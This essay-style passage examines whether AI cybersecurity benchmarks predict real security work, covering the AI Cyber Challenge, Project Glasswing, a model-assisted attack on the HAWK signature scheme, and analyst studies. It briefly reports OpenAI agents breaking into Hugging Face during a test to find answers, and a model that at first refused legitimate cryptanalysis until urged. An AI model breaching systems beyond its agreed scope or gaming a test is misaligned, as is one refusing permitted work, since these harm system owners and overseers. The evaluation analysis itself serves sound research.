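Cybench's contest tasks aren't a representative sample of security work. Of the 23 medium-difficulty tasks that Kouremetis and colleagues used, 13 were about cryptography and only four about websites. Most penetration testers probably spend much more time on websites and company networks than on breaking ciphers. A model that solves 80% of the cryptography tasks and 30% of the others would score 58% on this set. In a job where cryptography makes up 5% of the tasks, the same model would succeed at about 33%.

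The mix of tasks in a test may not match the mix in a particular job. Testers can correct for this by reporting a score for each kind of task, which readers can weight to match the job. The mismatch can make a model look less capable than it is, as well as more. A model that fails at hard puzzles may still be able to carry out ordinary attacks, because many real intrusions begin with a stolen password or a known vulnerability that nobody has patched. These can be easier to use than a puzzle that an expert designed to be difficult.

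Reweighting can't make up for parts of the job that are missing from the test. No agent in these contests has to ask a system's owner whether it is safe to restart a server, decide which of five urgent problems to leave until tomorrow, or persuade a manager to pay for a repair. The usual ranges also have no one defending them. The 2024 guidance from the SEI and OpenAI therefore recommends defining the real task before writing any questions. In June 2026, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a post by the British science department (DSIT) and the national cyber security agency (NCSC), still warned that testing in synthetic environments gives only a "limited understanding" of real use.

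On Stanford's network, GPT-5 did far better with ARTEMIS than with CyAgent, although its Cybench scores with the two were similar. This is evidence that contest scores can fail to predict performance on a job. Each agent had only one run on the network, so luck may account for some of the difference.

Research on intrusion detection had this problem before language models. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, compares studies that tested the same kinds of detection algorithm but disagreed about which was best. One ranked the random forest, an older method, first with 99.9% accuracy, ahead of neural networks with 98%. Two others ranked different neural networks first. Le argues that these contradictions are due more to test design than to the algorithms, because the studies differed in ways that can change a score by more than the gaps between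 the algorithms. Le concludes that a benchmark's headline accuracy is not a stable estimate of performance in a company.

The most direct way to find out whether a test score predicts professional performance is to check whether systems with higher scores go on to do better work. Employers can do this for an exam by comparing people's scores with their later performance on the job. This is harder for language models because developers may replace a model before anyone has collected enough results from its use.

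### Tests that stop being difficult

Security benchmarks now saturate quickly. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, a founder of the security company Armadin, says that its agents beat every public security benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered the tests "useless".

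Slater's company sells AI attack testing, so it has an interest in saying that public tests can't measure its agents. The meaning of "beat" is also unclear, since the best score Anthropic reported on the public benchmark CyberGym in February 2026 was 66%. Slater may mean that the agents outscored other systems, not that they reached the maximum. A buyer can still use a saturated test to check whether a much cheaper model has reached the same level, and a model that fails a test most others pass probably has a serious weakness.

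A test can't rank the best models once they all score near the maximum. Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of CyberMetric's questions are faulty, so a model that answered every question correctly might score only 97–98%. A higher score could mean that the model gave some of the same wrong answers as the answer key.

Making a test much harder doesn't always keep it informative for long. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to go unsolved "for a lot longer". When one model always fails a test and the next always succeeds, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did there, testers can tell that there was progress but not how much. A test with many levels of difficulty, or one that also records time and cost, remains informative for longer.

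### Evidence of danger and evidence for employment

People use the same test scores to judge whether a model is dangerous and whether it can be employed for security work, but these questions need different evidence. One success can show that a danger exists, but a company that wants to employ a model needs to know that it works reliably, raises few false alarms, and fails in predictable ways.

A low success rate can be alarming if an attacker can run the model many times, even though the model would be nearly worthless to a company that runs it only once per product. Suppose a model finds a serious zero-day in one run out of 200, at $50 per run. An attacker who can recognise the result would pay about $10,000 per vulnerability on average, which might be a bargain. A company that ran the model once on each of 200 products, each with one such vulnerability, would on average find one and miss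 199.

| | Evidence of danger | Evidence for employment |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | One genuine success may be enough | A high rate over many varied tasks |
| Failures | Do not rule the danger out | Staff must know when to expect them |
| False reports | Matter little if a program can check them | Each one takes up staff time |
| Safeguards | Off, because attackers may get round them | On, as the customer will have them |
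| Scaffold and budget | The best available | Those the company will use |

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity is a judgement about danger. OpenAI first gave it to a model in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. It responded with stronger protections against misuse and stricter isolation of the model inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has a separate section for the evaluations used to assess the same danger in the newer model.

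OpenAI's explanation of the rating does not specify how often the model succeeds or how many false reports it makes. That is reasonable for deciding on protections. If the model can break into well-protected systems at all, attackers can repeat the attempt, and waiting for a precise success rate could mean acting too late. But the rating is not a recommendation to use the model as a penetration tester.

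AISI is also assessing danger when it describes its Zero Energy results as a floor rather than a ceiling. If the lowest plausible estimate of a model's ability is already worrying, a government doesn't need to know the highest before it acts. But the floor doesn't guarantee customers a minimum level of performance. AISI tested the models on one small network, without their release safeguards. A customer could easily get worse results if their copy refuses some requests and their network is larger and uses cloud services.

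One success doesn't always establish a serious danger. GPT-6 Astra took control of part of a browser only after Irregular had switched off a protective layer, and nobody was defending Zero Energy. Results like these show that an attack is possible under the conditions of the test. How much harm attackers could do outside the test also depends on the success rate, the cost, and who can get access to the model.

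A test run can be worthless as a score and still be strong evidence that a model is dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to look for answers didn't solve their test, but they showed that they could break into a real company's systems. The break-in would also worry an employer, because a penetration tester who goes beyond the agreed target is a liability, however skilled. *GPT‑6 Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's security model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, so OpenAI evidently expects customers to care about this.

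Showing that a model is reliable takes far more runs than showing that it is dangerous. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 in computing. A large company could afford that, but the runs would have to cover many different networks, which would cost much more to build.

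### The case for benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that testers already know how to deal with most of these faults. Gray Swan and BB Arena keep their tasks private, and Irregular's FrontierCyber uses current products, so models are much less likely to have memorised the answers. But outsiders can't check private tasks for errors. The US government's plan for a classified benchmarking process, which Constantin reports, would protect the tasks even better, but the public couldn't judge the results.

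A result is more convincing when independent tests agree on it. If three tests each had a 20% chance of ranking two models in the wrong order, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong less than 1% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both FrontierCyber and Zero Energy. Different organisations built these tests, and one used individual products while the other used a whole network. A fault in one set of tasks is unlikely to explain both results, so Astra is almost certainly better than Sol at cyberattacks.

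Benchmarks are best at comparing models, because many of a test's faults affect both models in a similar way. An easy test raises both scores and a small budget lowers both, though not always equally. These faults are a bigger problem for a claim that a model can do a particular job. If no cyber range includes defenders, consistent results from ten of them still don't show whether a model could attack a defended network.

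## Results on real software and in real workplaces

In ordinary security work, there may be no flaw to find, and someone has to deal with whatever the model reports. GPT-6 Astra's zero-days in FrontierCyber and ARTEMIS's findings at Stanford came from tests run on real systems. Other projects aimed to do useful work, and they differ considerably in how much of that work people did and how far outsiders can check the results.

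### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team built a system that used language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, reports that seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help in the August 2025 final. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says teams earned points for finding a vulnerability, proving it existed and patching it correctly. Speed and accuracy also counted.

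The organisers had planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA elsewhere gives 86% and 68%, apparently by dividing by the 63 challenges in the final instead of the 70 flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%. All these totals pool the teams' results, so they are an upper limit on what any one system achieved.

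The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that 12 were in Java programs and six were in C programs, and that the affected program's developers had found and patched one of the C flaws in parallel. The teams supplied 11 patches, all for Java programs. Nobody knows how many other unplanted flaws the systems missed.

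DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, but the teams spent $359,000 on computing and found 72 distinct flaws, or about $5,000 per flaw. The figures differ because a proof and a patch could each count as a success, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Neither figure includes the two years of engineering or the $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams. Only $82,000 of the computing bill went on language models, so conventional software probably did a large part of the work.

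These results were better than the benchmarks of the time suggested. The best system in CyberGym's first results reproduced only 11.9% of known vulnerabilities, even with a description of each one. Planted flaws may be easier to find, but the comparison suggests that a model's performance in a simple scaffold was a poor predictor of how well the systems engineers could build around it would perform.

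DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important software and work with the people responsible for it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. If DARPA paid out the whole sum, it spent about $17,000 in prize money per vulnerability.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could find flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity within weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers.

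Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in two weeks a few months earlier, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The increase is impressive, but it would fairly measure the newer model's improvement only if both searches had been equally thorough.

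Anthropic withholds the details of most flaws until users have had time to install a patch. Publishing them earlier would help attackers, but withholding them leaves outsiders with little to check. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company "just says 'trust us'". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because a partner such as Microsoft can patch its own products without saying who or what found the flaw.

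For that part, Anthropic's staff scan the programs themselves. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the suspected flaws, and the software's maintainers, many of them volunteers, write the patches. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
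| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Of the findings that people reviewed, 94.2% were valid. That is far higher than the precision any model in the test on 150 functions would have on ordinary code. Part of the reason is probably that Mythos Preview can often demonstrate a flaw before reporting it. But reviewers prioritized the findings that looked most severe, so the rate may be lower among the other 31,590 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it.

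"Valid" is also defined broadly here, to include flaws that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, for instance because no attacker could reach the code. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a slower but more reliable measure of impact.

The number of patches is disputed. The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). VulnCheck called this a staggering failure compared with the 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair because the total includes flaws that nobody has reported to maintainers, who can hardly fix what they don't know about. If the dashboard is right, maintainers have patched about 12% of the findings reported to them.

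VulnCheck also found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and November. Over about the same period, the dashboard's total rose by 208 from the 421 noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The ledger seems to be the less complete record, since Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Still, Anthropic's own two counts differ by a factor of three, which gives outsiders reason to question both.

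Other parts of the critique are stronger. Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to about 1,670 in two months, and maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws when Anthropic reported them. The longer a finding waits for review, the more likely it is that someone else reports or fixes the flaw first. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. A team that prioritized its reports by Claude's ratings would therefore treat many ordinary bugs as urgent.

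VulnCheck's observation that attackers have used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities is a weaker argument. The project was meant to fix flaws before anyone used them, so a low number could mean either that the flaws were unimportant or that the project worked.

### Whether the newer model made the difference

In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). This estimate rests on benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI also reviewed the rest of the public evidence, where the gain in finding unknown flaws was much less clear.

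Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and people who suddenly search much harder will find more vulnerabilities with almost any tool. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so AISLE's result also leaves open how much of the increase is due to those abilities.

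A fair comparison would give an older model the same programs and the same budget. Without one, Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain was probably fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. Garrity's later figures cast some doubt on the model's judgement of severity, although a model that exaggerates severity may still judge it better than its predecessors did.

The tests had therefore predicted part of the outcome fairly well. The UK's AI Security Institute had seen continued improvement on contest tasks and a larger improvement on multi-step attacks, and the model turned out to be unusually good at exploiting flaws. But the project slowed down when people had to review thousands of reports and get volunteers to write patches, work that neither contest tasks nor cyber ranges include. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that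 some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

Companies that fix their own code can move faster because they don't have to wait for someone outside the company to read a report. Anthropic reports that customers of its scanning product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with the less capable Claude Opus 4.7.

### What maintainers say

Maintainers had good reason to distrust machine-written vulnerability reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains a widely used encryption library, described those he saw in early 2025 as "appalling". *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's reports were as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. Working exploits helped most, because engineers could use them to confirm a flaw immediately.

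Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the change to better models, whose CyberGym scores rose from under 20% to over 85% in less than two years. The timing fits this explanation, but bad reports usually describe something that isn't a flaw, and CyberGym includes no such cases.

By May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 unreviewed findings at their request. In October, when it had more candidate findings than its reviewers could handle, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up. Before the launch, penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version and judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid.

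Results were much less favourable for curl, a data-transfer program built into many devices. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine awaited a verdict. Vulnerabilities therefore made up 24% of the 25 settled reports, compared with 99% of the 97 findings.

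Both results could be accurate. Experts and several AI tools had already searched curl's code, which left few flaws to find, and a smaller share of a scanner's reports is correct when flaws are rare. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of the vulnerable functions in a program and 0.1% of the harmless ones. If one function in 100 is vulnerable, 90% of the scanner's reports are correct, but if only three in 10,000 are vulnerable, 21% are correct. The 97 findings were also all rated high or critical, and curl's maintainers may define a vulnerability more narrowly than the testers did.

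The best-kept projects will therefore tend to get the worst reports and few new discoveries. A search that finds almost nothing is still mildly reassuring, but it takes up maintainers' time, which neither the price of the scan nor Anthropic's count of valid findings reflects.

Time for security work is scarce, and unpaid volunteers do most of this work for JavaScript software. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) describes how the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security operations for almost three weeks in September and October, following an earlier break by curl. The foundation had published a record 34 vulnerabilities in September before it stopped on the 17th. Staff kept watching for emergencies during the pause, and none came.

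### Attacking a signature scheme

Security experts routinely find errors in programs, but finding a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption is rarer and usually takes a specialist. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers hoped it would withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an official US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

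*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher used Mythos Preview to develop a cryptographic attack. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model read the published research, proposed ideas and criticised each other's work. One copy rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use.

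The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had yet used HAWK to protect real data. Anthropic could check the result by running the attack from start to finish. It told HAWK's designers about a month before publishing.

The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition, which is stronger confirmation of the attack than any benchmark score. They were impressed, but Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that two cryptographers had already made progress towards such an attack, and one of the two believes that only "one modest step" was missing. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step.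 A person reached similar results later the same week.

With help from a non-specialist, the model did in 60 hours what specialists were close to doing. That is still expert work by any ordinary standard, since most research builds on other people's work. But it is weaker evidence that a model could find a new line of attack by itself.

Mythos Preview's second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack of the same type, but only on a weakened version of AES that cryptographers use for study. At first it refused to try, on the grounds that improvement was impossible, and its user had to keep urging it on. The attack can't be run in practice, so people had to check the argument for it. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that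 it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) describes the two results as very different in quality.

### Proofs, and a discovery that nobody may see

Checking takes much less human time when a program can do it. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after patching bugs it found. Such a proof covers every input within its stated limits, not just the inputs that somebody tests. Similar work on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, once took 20 person-years.

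People still have to decide what to prove. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of flaw. The properties proved for each library are therefore more useful to know than the number of libraries. Readers also can't tell from the 123 successes how many libraries Claude failed on.

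On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the announcement, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their own move to newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

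This result could be far more important than the HAWK attack, because people depend on these algorithms. A government agency confirmed it, which makes it credible. But outsiders can't tell how much of the work the models did, what it cost, or how close human researchers had come, which are the details that made it possible to judge the HAWK attack.

### Analysts working with an assistant

In 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested whether an AI assistant helps security professionals investigate alerts. In the trial of 148 people, published as *Beyond the Hype*, those with the assistant finished their investigations 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate than those without it. Dropzone AI, which sells such an assistant, commissioned the study.

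The study had a respectable number of participants, but they investigated only two prepared alerts. More participants would have made the averages for those two alerts more precise without revealing much about other alerts. Two alerts also cannot show what happens over a month in which nearly every alert is harmless, when an analyst may stop checking an assistant that is usually right.

Studies of live work avoid the artificial setting of tests but have other problems. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, found that adopting Microsoft's assistant was associated with a 30% shorter average time to resolve an incident. They work for Microsoft, and they acknowledge that they could not show that the assistant caused the difference. Organisations that adopt it may also be improving their security operations in other ways.

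*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 analysts who sent a language model 3,090 queries over ten months. They mostly asked it to explain an unfamiliar command or improve the wording of a report, and seldom let it make important decisions. If that is typical, tests of whether a model can judge an alert without human help measure something few analysts have wanted from it so far. Leaving the decision to a person also limits the harm from a wrong answer.

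The remaining evidence is mainly anecdotal. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Without knowing how many legitimate transfers the model also flagged, we can't tell whether other banks should use it this way.

### Missing denominators

In most of these cases, the share of attempts that succeed is unknown, because companies announce successes and seldom announce failures. The AI Cyber Challenge is an exception for its planted flaws, because DARPA knew how many there were and published the total.

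Leaving out failures also makes a result look cheaper. The $100,000 for the HAWK attack, for example, doesn't include the cost of any similar projects that failed. Anthropic names five other ciphers and functions on which the model made some progress, but doesn't say how many it made no progress on. Readers who see only the successes can't tell whether a method works most of the time or worked only once.

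Selective reporting can also make the models look worse than they are. Partners in Project Glasswing may not disclose flaws found in their own products, and the curl results became widely known partly because Stenberg writes about them publicly. A maintainer who receives a few good reports and fixes the flaws has less reason to write about it.

Developers could report their results better without revealing any flaws. For a scanning project, the developer could publish the number of programs scanned, including those where the model found nothing, the total spending, and the hours people spent on review. It could count duplicates separately and let maintainers give the final verdict on each finding. It could also have people check a random sample of the unreviewed candidates to estimate how many are real. A sample of 400 from Glasswing's 31,590 unreviewed candidates would give a margin of error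 of at most five percentage points.

For research such as the attack on HAWK, the developer could register each target and budget before starting, then report every outcome. Anthropic already does something similar for individual flaws. Its ledger contains a digital fingerprint of each finding, which reveals nothing at first but lets anyone check the details once they are published. Recording fingerprints of planned attempts in the same way would show how many failed.
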